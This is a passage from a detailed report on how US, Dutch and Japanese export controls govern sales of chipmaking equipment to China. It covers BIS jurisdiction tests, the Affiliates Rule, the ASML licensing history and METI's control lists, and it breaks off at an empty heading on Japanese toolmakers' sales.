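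These restrictions affect Chinese companies more than allied ones. In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in most allied countries, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American engineer at Tokyo Electron can therefore service a machine in China that the same engineer could not service while working for a Chinese toolmaker. The restrictions never applied to Tokyo Electron's Japanese engineers unless they held American residency or worked in the United States. Washington depends largely on allied law to control how foreign staff service foreign machines.

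### When a foreign machine falls under US law

A machine needs a US license only if it is under US jurisdiction and a rule requires a license for that sale. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force on August 17, 2026, covers jurisdiction.

Anything made in the United States remains under US jurisdiction wherever it goes. Anything in the United States is also covered, even a foreign machine that is only passing through. A machine built abroad that never enters the United States can still fall under US jurisdiction because of the American parts inside it or the technology used to make it or its parts.

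Under the *de minimis* rule, a machine falls under US jurisdiction if US content makes up more than a set share of its value. To calculate the share, the exporter adds up the value of the controlled US parts and any US software supplied with the machine, then divides the total by the machine's value. The limit is 25% for sales to China and 10% for sales to a few countries under stricter US embargoes, such as Iran.

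Suppose a Korean company sells a Chinese factory a $4 million etching machine that contains $600,000 of controlled US parts. Those parts make up 15% of the machine's value, so this test does not bring it under US law. If the parts were worth $1.2 million, the share would be 30%, and the company would have to follow the US rules. The exporter does this calculation itself and must keep a record of how it did so.

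Under the normal rule, an allied toolmaker can stay outside US jurisdiction by keeping American content low. BIS has set the limit at zero for much chipmaking equipment. A machine on the short list that is going to Macau or a D:5 country falls under US jurisdiction if it contains a single US-origin chip from the relevant parts of the control list, whatever the chip's value. BIS also applies a zero limit to most other 3B equipment when the buyer is a footnote 5 company, or when the exporter knows that a factory in one of those places will use it to produce advanced logic chips or DRAM. Both provisions have exceptions for particular countries.

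### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule covers machines that contain no American parts but still depend on American technology. Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, counts eleven versions of the rule, on subjects including satellites, supercomputers and sales to Russia. In December 2024 BIS added two versions for chipmaking equipment.

An exporter first checks the machine's export control classification number (ECCN), because each version of the rule covers only certain equipment. The exporter then checks whether the machine has any of the three kinds of link to American technology that count under the equipment versions.

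The most direct link is the toolmaker's use of specified American technology or software to make the machine. For machines on the short list, only technology and software under ECCNs 3D992 and 3E992 count.

The machine also qualifies if the foreign plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is a product of American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. A machine designed without American help could therefore still fall under the rule because of the equipment in the toolmaker's plant.

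The last link is the broadest. A machine qualifies if it contains something that came from such a plant, and BIS specifies that one chip is enough. The chip's designer need not be American. A Korean-designed control chip that TSMC made with American equipment would be enough, and so would a chip from a plant with no American production machines if the company that packaged or tested it relied on American equipment. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, and most chip factories use American equipment, so few machines are likely to fall outside this test.

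The exporter must also know where the machine is going or who is involved in the purchase. The two equipment versions differ mainly on this point.

| | Version for the short list | Footnote 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The most advanced machines in 3B001 and 3B002 | Most other 3B equipment, including older machines |
| Destination or buyer | Anyone in Macau or a D:5 country | Footnote 5 companies, and companies at factories in Macau or a D:5 country that produce advanced logic chips or DRAM |
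| Link to US technology | Any of the three links | Any of the three links |

The footnote 5 version also covers factories whose owners BIS has never listed, but it omits factories that make only advanced NAND. A Korean toolmaker could therefore sell an older etching machine to an unlisted Chinese NAND factory without triggering either version, although an American company would need a license to ship the same model from the United States.

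A foreign toolmaker may find it hard to apply these tests, since it has to know how its suppliers made their chips. BIS has published a model certificate in which a supplier can state that an item would fall under US jurisdiction if it went to a restricted place or buyer. Suppliers don't have to provide one, and a toolmaker that has one must still check for itself. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular product needs a license. It may do so by telephone, as long as written notice follows within two working days.

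### The 33 excluded countries

The two new versions would have given BIS a veto over most advanced Japanese and Dutch equipment sold to China if they had applied everywhere. BIS avoided this by exempting certain countries from the license requirements. CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* lists 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The page is a copy of Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the regulations, which the site checked in December 2025. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list, nor are Israel, Singapore and Malaysia.

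In return, Washington expected the exempted governments to control the same equipment under their own laws. The supplement lists only the countries' names. It does not state this expectation or set any conditions or deadline, so a government does not automatically lose its place on the list if it approves a sale that BIS would have refused.

A separate provision on older immersion lithography machines is more explicit. BIS applies a zero *de minimis* limit to these machines when they are destined for use in making advanced logic chips, unless the country of export has put them on its own control list. According to a note to the provision, Japan added this equipment to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, both for exports to all regions. The provision is good evidence of what BIS wanted from its partners, but it only requires a country to list the machines, so a government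 could meet the condition while approving every export application.

Washington probably gave up little by excluding members such as Latvia and Iceland, which are not significant suppliers of chipmaking machines. By excluding Japan and the Netherlands, it gave up direct control over some of the most important toolmakers outside the United States and trusted the two governments to control them instead. BIS can take a country off the list by amending its regulations, and the MATCH Act would override the exclusion for countries that fail to adopt matching controls.

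The exclusion also applies only to the equipment rules. Timewell points out that it does not protect shipments from Japan under the version for advanced chips or under two other Entity List versions, marked by footnotes 1 and 4. Huawei is a footnote 1 company, so a Japanese exporter may need a US license for a sale involving Huawei even though it would not need one to sell a similar machine to a footnote 5 chipmaker.

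### One etching machine shipped from three countries

Suppose a footnote 5 factory in China orders an etching machine that is on the short list. The machine contains a control chip that an American company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan with American equipment. Controlled US parts make up less than 25% of the machine's value. The license requirements depend on where the machine ships from.

| Shipped from | US license | Exporting country's own license |
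|---|---|---|
| Japan | Not needed under the equipment rules | Needed from Japan if its control list covers the machine |
| South Korea | Needed | Also needed from South Korea if its control list covers the machine |
| United States | Needed | The US license is the only one |

In the Japanese case, the chip gives the machine the necessary link to American technology, but the sale needs no US license because Japan is excluded from that requirement. The Japanese government decides whether to allow the sale. If it approves, or if the machine is not on its control list, BIS cannot stop the shipment under these rules.

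Shipping the same machine with the same chip from South Korea requires a US license. The exporter must apply to BIS, which will probably refuse, given the usual presumption of denial for listed companies. Approval from Seoul would not change this, because under the EAR, complying with a foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with US law. Likewise, a US license would not excuse the exporter from obtaining a Korean one. US law would treat a shipment from Taiwan the same way.

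When the machine is exported from the United States, the EAR applies because the machine is in the country, regardless of the chip. The exporter needs a license because of both the machine and the buyer.

The exclusion depends on the place of shipment, so a Japanese toolmaker that ships from a factory in South Korea needs a US license for a machine that it could ship from Japan without one. This gives the company a reason to serve Chinese customers from Japan. It also puts Korean toolmakers at a disadvantage, because they need a US license for sales that their Japanese competitors can make with the Japanese government's approval.

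The results are the same for older machines when the buyer is a footnote 5 company. If the buyer is an unlisted factory that makes only 28-nanometer logic chips with planar transistors, the Korean exporter doesn't need a US license for an ordinary 3B991 machine. The buyer's identity matters most for this kind of equipment, and a Chinese chipmaker that can order through an unlisted subsidiary has an obvious way around the rule.

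### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, addressed that problem with its 50% ownership test. BIS adds together the stakes of all listed owners. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold. Indirect stakes count too, so listed owners cannot avoid the rule by using a chain of holding companies.

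The rule depends only on ownership, so it would not automatically apply to a subsidiary that a listed company controls through its board while holding 45% of the shares. The rule also excludes companies in the United States, even those wholly owned by a listed company.

When a company has several listed owners, the strictest restriction on any of them applies to the company, as Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains. If one owner is subject to a foreign direct product rule, so is the subsidiary. For example, if a footnote 5 chipmaker owns 10% of a new factory and a listed company without a footnote owns 40%, the whole factory would receive footnote 5 treatment.

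Under the Affiliates Rule, a Korean toolmaker would have needed a US license to sell the older etching machine to the 28-nanometer factory if a footnote 5 company owned 60% of the factory. Without the rule, the toolmaker needs no US license as long as the parent company takes no part in the purchase and will not use the machine. A Japanese toolmaker would not need one under the equipment rules, with or without the Affiliates Rule.

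Exporters objected less to the principle than to the work it might create. Checking a customer's name against a government list takes seconds, but tracing the customer's owners through several countries can take weeks and may fail.

That ranking of exporters' concerns is only an inference from law firms' advice, which deals mostly with screening customers, and no survey of exporters supports it. If an exporter has reason to think a listed company owns part of a customer, the rule requires the exporter to find out how much. If the exporter can't, it may need a license before going ahead.

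The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earths and to issue general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to National Law Review. Gallium and germanium are used in some chips.

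On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the agreement. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) noted that the rule's status was still unsettled because BIS had not yet changed the date in its regulations. The suspension was due to end on November 9, so companies had to prepare for the rule's return without knowing whether it would happen. BIS issued the extension on November 5, and it took effect on the day the original suspension expired.

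As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule remains suspended through January 10, 2027. BIS has neither repealed nor changed it. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. BIS has also put off considering the public comments on the original rule, so companies don't know whether a later version would be narrower.

Lawyers disagree about whether exporters must investigate a customer's ownership while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring say they must. But the rule itself created that duty, and according to the National Law Review, BIS's 2025 suspension covered every change the rule had made. The duty therefore seems to be suspended too. Even so, a cautious exporter would still check, because a sale agreed in December might not ship until after the rule returns.

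## The Netherlands: the first ally to restrict its own toolmaker

The Netherlands is one of the 33 countries that BIS excludes from its newest equipment rules, so the Dutch government decides on most sales of Dutch machines to China. Most of these decisions concern ASML, which is based in Veldhoven and dominates the world market for lithography machines. The government first kept one of ASML's machines from China in 2019, four years before it published any rule aimed at advanced chipmaking equipment.

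### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the buyer as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, though ASML never confirmed it. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale under US law. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that American parts made up less than 25% of its value, too little to give the US jurisdiction over the sale.

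With only persuasion left, US officials held at least four rounds of talks with their Dutch counterparts, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on July 18, officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's license had expired unused on June 30. The Dutch government did not renew it, and the $150 million machine never shipped.

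Washington didn't need a new rule because the Wassenaar Arrangement already covered lithography equipment and ASML already needed a Dutch license for EUV machines. The Dutch government could stop the sale by not issuing another license. It declined to discuss individual cases, so it never had to explain its decision in public. Fortune (2024) attributes the ban to US rules imposed in 2019, but this is probably a mistake. Van Gerven pointed out at the time, in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, that the United States had no formal means of stopping the sale.

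The same approach could not work for deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the next best kind. ASML could ship them to China without a Dutch license, so the Netherlands had to write a rule to restrict them.

### The understanding of January 2023

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States that they would restrict exports of some of their chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published it, and CSIS still called it a "reported" deal two years later. Outsiders have to infer its terms from the rules the Dutch and Japanese governments later issued and from what former officials have said. The rules suggest that each government agreed to put certain advanced machines on its own control list.

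The understanding did not include controls on services or named companies. Kevin Wolf told the Senate that it also contained nothing specific to the production of chipmaking equipment in China. A Dutch company could therefore still sell Chinese toolmakers components that the Dutch list did not cover, even if an American competitor could not.

The secrecy probably had legal and diplomatic reasons. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the new controls as "country-neutral", a description that would have been hard to maintain alongside a published agreement to restrict China. The government also had to justify the controls by risks to public security, and a promise to an ally is not such a risk. It also faced the threat of retaliation from China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian,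 warned that closer alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences", according to CSIS.

Without a public text, nobody outside the three governments can judge whether an ally has done what it promised, and Washington can keep asking for more, as it soon did. When the Dutch rules appeared in June 2023, van Gerven's *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* cited a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

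### Which machines need a Dutch license

The first Dutch order took effect on September 1, 2023. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the text of the order, prohibits exports of listed equipment from the Netherlands without a license from the trade minister. It names no target country, but applicants must identify the final destination and end user. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

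Two measurements determine whether the order covers a DUV machine. One is resolution, the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, which must be 45 nanometers or less. The order calculates it as follows:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometer light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of about 36 nanometers. A dry machine, which has air instead of water between the lens and the silicon, cannot have an aperture above 1. Its resolution is therefore 48 nanometers at best, and the order does not cover dry machines.

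The other measurement is overlay, the misalignment between one layer and an earlier layer printed by the same machine. In 2023 the limit was 1.50 nanometers, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. The government has since extended the controls.

| In force from | Change | ASML immersion models affected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2023 | License for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, some deposition machines, and the protective films used on EUV masks | NXT:2000i and later |
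| September 7, 2024 | License for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| April 1, 2025 | License for more deposition machines, some cleaning and inspection machines, lithography software, and upgrades that speed up listed immersion machines by at least 1% | Upgrades for all the models above |
| November 15, 2025 | Control of the most precise immersion machines moves from the Dutch list to the EU list | NXT:2000i and later |

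After the 2023 order, ASML still had licenses to ship some of the newer machines until the end of the year. A few weeks before these ran out, ASML canceled some of the remaining shipments to China at the request of US officials, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) does not mention the request, but reports that the Dutch government partly revoked a license for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Both accounts may be true, in which case Washington was still getting results through informal pressure after the Netherlands had adopted formal rules.

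### How licensing of the older models moved to The Hague

In October 2023 BIS restricted the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch order did not cover, citing the American parts in them. The restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced factories, but ASML now needed Dutch licenses for its newer machines and US licenses for some sales of its older ones. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to a Reuters report carried in XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

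BIS's zero *de minimis* limit for these machines does not apply if the exporting country controls them itself. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) therefore added them to the Dutch list. From September 7, 2024, ASML applied for export licenses to the Dutch government instead of the US one. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change with no expected effect on its finances. The order took effect the day after it was published, so Chinese buyers had no time to repeat their stockpiling of summer 2023.

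The Dutch requirement covers more sales than the US one did, because it applies to every export outside the EU, not only shipments to advanced factories. It may still block fewer of them. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says officials assess each application individually and that the measure "is not an export ban". Washington wanted the license requirement, but it no longer decides who receives a license.

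### What The Hague and Brussels each control

An EU regulation lists the dual-use goods that need a license to leave the Union, and national governments decide on the applications. Article 9 also lets a government control goods that are not on the list, but only for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power to issue its own orders, arguing that advanced chips could be crucial to weapons.

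The European Commission can add items to the common list, and in September 2025 it added much of the equipment that the Netherlands had been controlling alone, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) explains. The EU now requires its members to control some of the most important machines, although CSIS had written earlier in 2025 that it could not require them to control semiconductor technologies.

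An exporter now needs a license to ship an NXT:2000i out of the EU from any member state. The 1970i and 1980i are still only on the Dutch list, which does not cover transfers to other EU countries, as Baker McKenzie (2023) noted of the original order. Whether a German chipmaker would need a license to sell a used 1980i to China would depend on German law. This probably matters little for new machines, because ASML ships most of them from the Netherlands.

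American negotiators have to deal with both the Dutch government and the European Commission. The Dutch government can refuse a license or extend its own control list within weeks, but only the Commission can change the list for the whole EU. Both oppose the MATCH Act.

### How the Dutch rules differ from the American ones

Dutch and US controls are most alike in the machines they list. Both require a license to send advanced immersion machines to China, and the 2025 Dutch order added many of the deposition and inspection machines that Washington was concerned about. They differ mainly in how license applications are reviewed. BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned factories, while the Dutch government has announced no such presumption. Observers still expected it to refuse Chinese orders for the NXT:2000i and later models from the start.

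The difference is much wider for controls on named companies. CSIS found that EU countries have no counterpart to the Entity List and can restrict a particular company only through sanctions. Dutch officials can refuse to license the sale of a listed machine to SMIC, but a dry DUV machine needs no license, whoever buys it. The US equipment rules don't fill this gap because they exclude shipments from the Netherlands. However, ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, states that US license requirements for certain Chinese companies have restricted what it can supply, particularly items of American origin.

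The Dutch orders restrict servicing only in part. They cover specially designed parts for listed machines and the software and technology needed to use those machines, and EU law defines "use" to include maintenance and repair. ASML therefore needs a license to send such a part or a repair manual to China. But the orders do not restrict the repair work itself, so an engineer already in China can service a machine with parts and knowledge already there. US rules require a license for an American company to do the same work at an advanced Chinese factory.

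In April 2024 the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing machines they had sold to China before the Dutch controls began, according to Fortune. The Dutch government has not imposed such a ban. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added a law on strategic services to the legal basis for the controls, but the explanatory note presents this as tidying up the law and mentions no limit on maintenance.

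Without a new law, Dutch officials could make servicing much harder by refusing licenses for parts. ASML's revenue from China suggests that they have not done so on a large scale.

### What China bought from ASML

ASML reports its sales in two ways, and press reports often confuse them. System sales cover only machines, while total net sales also include servicing and upgrades, which made up a quarter of ASML's €32.7 billion in revenue in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. China buys a larger share of the machines than of the servicing, so its share of system sales is higher than its share of total net sales.

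| Period | China's share of system sales | China's share of total net sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | – |
| 2024 | 41% | 36.1% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% |
| January to September 2026 | – | 19% |

The shares of total sales for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's annual report. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives the shares of system sales for the same years, and the Hindustan Times gives the figures for 2022 and 2026. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) mistakenly reports China's 33% share of system sales in 2025 as a share of total sales, which would overstate ASML's Chinese revenue by about €1.3 billion.

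Subtracting ASML's system sales in China from its total sales there gives a rough estimate of what it earns from servicing and upgrades in the country. In 2025 total sales were about €9.5 billion and system sales about €8.1 billion, a difference of €1.4 billion. The same calculation for 2024 gives about €1.3 billion. These estimates are close to the usual figure for the annual service revenue at risk from the US bill, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

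China's share of ASML's machine sales nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, the period in which the Netherlands introduced its controls. In 2024 and 2025 together, China bought about €17 billion of machines. The rise shows that the rules still allowed large sales, but the controls may still have had an effect, since China received no EUV machines and Caixin attributes the surge partly to a backlog of earlier orders. ASML's regional shares combine older immersion machines, which can help make advanced chips, with dry machines, which mostly make simpler ones, so they do not show how much of the €17 billion went toward the chips Washington is worried about.

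In January 2026 ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% for the year, partly because chipmakers elsewhere were buying more EUV machines to meet demand for AI. ASML forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, so a 20% share would be worth €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion, 18% to 28% less than in 2025. ASML was also set to keep selling DUV machines to China. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, warned the Secretary of State that ASML planned to begin shipping some of them as soon as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

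## Japan: equipment controls that name no target country

Japan and the Netherlands were the two allies in the January 2023 understanding with Washington. Japan has several dominant toolmakers, whereas the Netherlands has one. Tokyo Electron, the largest in Japan, sells machines for coating, deposition, etching and cleaning. Screen Holdings specializes in cleaning, Kokusai Electric in deposition, Advantest in chip testers, and Disco in machines that grind and cut wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. BIS exempts shipments from Japan from its newest equipment rules, so the Japanese government decides whether to allow most of these companies' sales to China.

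Since 2023, Japan has added many advanced chipmaking machines to its export control list. It has done much less to restrict who buys unlisted machines or who repairs machines already in China.

### What METI decides

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires a license to export specified goods, and Article 25 requires a license to transfer specified technology, such as blueprints, to a foreign country or person. The Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry issues both kinds of license, and the ministry (METI) drafts the rules and inspects exporters.

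METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) describes three layers of law. The Act provides the framework, cabinet orders list the categories of goods and technology, and METI's ministerial orders set the technical specifications. METI can therefore add a machine to an existing category or change a threshold without asking the Cabinet or parliament, but a new category needs a cabinet order.

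The Act allows Japan to control items that are not on the lists agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement. CSIS explains that, under Article 48, Japan can control an item unilaterally if exporting it "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security".

Much of the present system dates from 1987, when US intelligence discovered that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Under American pressure, Japan rewrote the Act and set up the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a nongovernmental body that supports the export control system. Toshiba Machine had broken restrictions that Japan had accepted as a member of COCOM. Washington's current requests are harder to meet because no international agreement covers the sales it wants Japan to restrict.

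### The 23 items of July 2023

On May 23, 2023, METI published an order adding 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the control list from July 23. The change required only a ministerial order. METI said the purpose was to prevent military use, and acknowledged that it had taken other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment into account.

| Process step | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down thin films of metals such as tungsten and cobalt |
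| Lithography | 4 | Immersion lithography machines, and machines that coat wafers for EUV lithography |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that strip residue and oxide from a wafer before copper goes on |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that remove silicon-germanium and leave the silicon beside it |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that heat metal in a vacuum so that it fills gaps in the wiring |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks for defects |

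Nearly half the items are for deposition, where Japanese companies compete with American ones such as Applied Materials. The etching equipment in the example matters for the newest logic chips, whose transistors have a gate wrapped all the way around the silicon. Manufacturers build this "gate-all-around" structure by removing layers of silicon-germanium from between layers of silicon.

The order also covers software for using the listed machines and the technology needed to design or make them. A Japanese toolmaker therefore can't avoid the control by sending its drawings to a Chinese manufacturer. It can still sell that manufacturer unlisted components, as a Dutch company can.

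### How the type of license singles out China

CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that the order applies to every destination. The minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that the government did not have "one particular country in mind". Much of the press coverage, however, presented the order as a measure against China.

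The procedure nevertheless depends on the destination. According to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), exporters need an individual license from METI for China but can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* describes an alternative to individual licenses, the bulk license, which covers a range of transactions and is open to applicants with a well-run internal control system.

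If a Japanese company sells listed deposition machines to a factory in Taiwan and another in China, a suitable bulk license lets it ship to Taiwan without applying separately for each sale. METI must approve each sale to the Chinese factory, so it can examine the buyer and refuse. This requirement applies to every country outside the group of 42, including China.

Japan's equipment controls name no target country, so Japan can restrict sales to China without openly conflicting with the Wassenaar principle that controls should not target a particular state.

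Japan's equipment controls do not commit METI to refusing any license application. CSIS cites a Reuters report from July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. The United States and Japan can therefore both require a license to sell the same machine to the same Chinese factory, but only the Japanese company may have a realistic chance of getting one.

### Additions since 2024

METI has changed the list several times since the original order.

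| In force from | Main changes affecting chips |
|---|---|
| September 8, 2024 | New thresholds for seven of the 23 items; controls on some electron microscopes and on technology for gate-all-around transistors |
| May 28, 2025 | Controls on further equipment, materials, software and chips |
| February 14, 2026 | Controls on modules containing large programmable chips; new wording for AI chips |

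In 2024 METI revised seven items: four for deposition, two for cleaning and one for lithography. It wanted a "level playing field" with countries that had updated their own controls. METI also added scanning electron microscopes designed to photograph the circuits in chips, and software that produces layered design files. A company could use the two together to copy a competitor's chip, which was probably METI's concern.

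The 2025 additions followed the US equipment rules of December 2024. The day after those rules came out, the consultancy The Asia Group wrote in its memo *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that it expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce related controls in exchange for their exclusion. METI proposed 21 additions in January 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) lists testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips among their subjects.

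This time METI needed Cabinet approval, and in March 2025 the Cabinet approved new control categories, including cryogenic coolers and certain silicon and germanium materials. METI presented the changes as those of a "responsible" country with advanced technology, acting in coordination with others, and did not mention the American exclusion. The timing still makes it likely that Japan added the controls in exchange for the exclusion.

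The additions took effect almost six months after the US rules. During those months, a toolmaker in Japan could ship a machine that was on both the new American and new Japanese lists to China without a license under either set of equipment rules. Chinese buyers had a similar opportunity in the summer of 2023.

Japan also controls AI chips, with a threshold of 6,000 TPP. METI's example is a chip that performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (750 × 8 = 6,000). The main US threshold is lower, at 4,800. The H100 is far above both, but some weaker chips need a US license for China and are not on Japan's list. Japan makes few such processors, so this gap matters mostly for chips that pass through Japan.

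The February 2026 change to this entry appears to remove a condition, although METI describes it as a matter of wording. The earlier text covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS had dropped its own data-transfer condition in October 2023.

The other chip-related change in February covers modules built around field-programmable chips, whose circuits the user can rearrange after purchase. According to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025), the change reflects agreements in the international export control groups. The February amendments added no chipmaking machines to the controls.

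### The catch-all controls since October 2025

METI can also require a license for unlisted goods if they might contribute to weapons. Before October 2025, this catch-all control had different rules for weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. For conventional weapons, exporters to China and most other countries needed a license only if METI notified them that one was required.

CISTEC (2025) reports METI's objections to the old system. An exporter that asked METI about a doubtful sale risked receiving such a notice, while a competitor that did not ask could ship. Japan's allies had also begun to require exporters to apply for a license whenever they knew of a military use. In its own explanation, METI adds that Japanese machine tools and electronic components were found to have been used in weapons production after Russia invaded Ukraine.

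Since October 9, 2025, exporters of certain goods have had to apply for a license without waiting for a notice from METI if they confirm that the goods will go into conventional weapons, or if the buyer's background raises concern about weapons development. METI's examples include machine tools, integrated circuits, aircraft parts and inspection equipment, but not chipmaking machines in general. However, METI (2025) defines the goods by customs code, so a particular chipmaking machine may still be covered. For other unlisted goods going to China, the conventional-weapons control still applies only if METI notifies the exporter.

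To help exporters check their customers, METI publishes a list of foreign organizations that may be involved in weapons programs. The version in force since October 2025 has 835 names, 87 more than before, from 15 countries and regions. Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* put the number of Chinese organizations on the list at around 110 in February 2025. METI stresses that the list is not an embargo, but an exporter must apply for a license to supply a listed organization unless it is clear the goods will not be used for weapons.

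Exporters usually don't have to look for documents beyond those they obtain in the normal course of business, according to METI's (2025) answers to their questions. A press report linking a buyer to conventional weapons is not enough to meet the condition about buyers. The information must come from the contract, from documents the exporter has received or from the importer. But the export is illegal if the exporter's sales staff had the information before shipment, even if its compliance staff found it only afterward.

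The US rule on remote access is much stricter, because BIS can count a data center's failure to disclose information about its clients against the seller of the chips. A Japanese exporter has less reason to press an evasive buyer for answers, since a document it never received generally can't trigger the license requirement.

METI also gained the power to notify exporters that they need a license to ship unlisted goods to any of 27 trusted countries, which include the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan. Previously, buyers in Russia or elsewhere could avoid the catch-all controls by ordering through a company in one of these countries.

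### Could METI stop a sale to SMIC?

If SMIC ordered an etching machine that is on no Japanese control list, a Japanese toolmaker could supply it without a license unless the catch-all controls applied, whereas an American toolmaker would need a license because SMIC is on the Entity List.

METI could apply them by sending the company a notice, and could then refuse the license. It would need to connect the machine to weapons, and showing that SMIC makes advanced chips would not be enough. METI could argue that some of those chips end up in military equipment. But according to CSIS, as of March 2025 Japan had not accepted the similar reasoning behind the US services controls, or publicly restricted Chinese chip companies as the United States has.

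Japan has a legal route for banning exports to named Chinese organizations and has already used it in its sanctions on Russia. METI's November 2025 presentation lists 56 organizations outside Russia and Belarus to which those sanctions prohibit exports, and 31 of them are in China.

A ban on SMIC would be a bigger step, because it would target China's own industry rather than support for Russia's war. Japan would also struggle to present it as aimed at no particular country. Still, the precedent suggests that political reluctance is a greater obstacle than a lack of legal power.

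### Repairs and engineers

Japan has less power over servicing. The 2023 order covers software for using the listed machines, but METI's summary mentions technology only for designing and making them, not for maintaining them. The Dutch orders also cover technology for repairs. METI can still refuse a license for listed software and for any replacement part that meets the description of a listed item.

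Japan cannot readily stop repairs to chipmaking equipment in China. According to CSIS, it controls services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction. A Tokyo Electron engineer can therefore travel to an advanced Chinese factory and fix an etching machine, provided the visit involves no controlled software or technology. METI's later changes to the control list concerned goods, software and technology, and its revision of the catch-all controls concerned weapons, so neither created a general control on maintenance.

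Japan's controls apply to Japanese engineers who take jobs in China only if they transfer controlled technology. An engineer needs a license under Article 25 to give a Chinese toolmaker the controlled drawings for a deposition machine, but not to work there using only general skill and experience. Under the US persons rule, an American could need a license for the same job even without transferring controlled technology.

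To deal with part of the problem, METI proposed a scheme in 2024, described by CISTEC, under which the government and industry share information when companies plan to pass designated technologies abroad, for instance by building a factory there. METI reasoned that technology is harder to control than goods once it has left, because its users and uses can change. More technologies came under the scheme in January 2026. The scheme may discourage a company from moving sensitive work to China, but it was designed for corporate projects and does little about an individual who changes employers.

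### What the toolmakers sell to China

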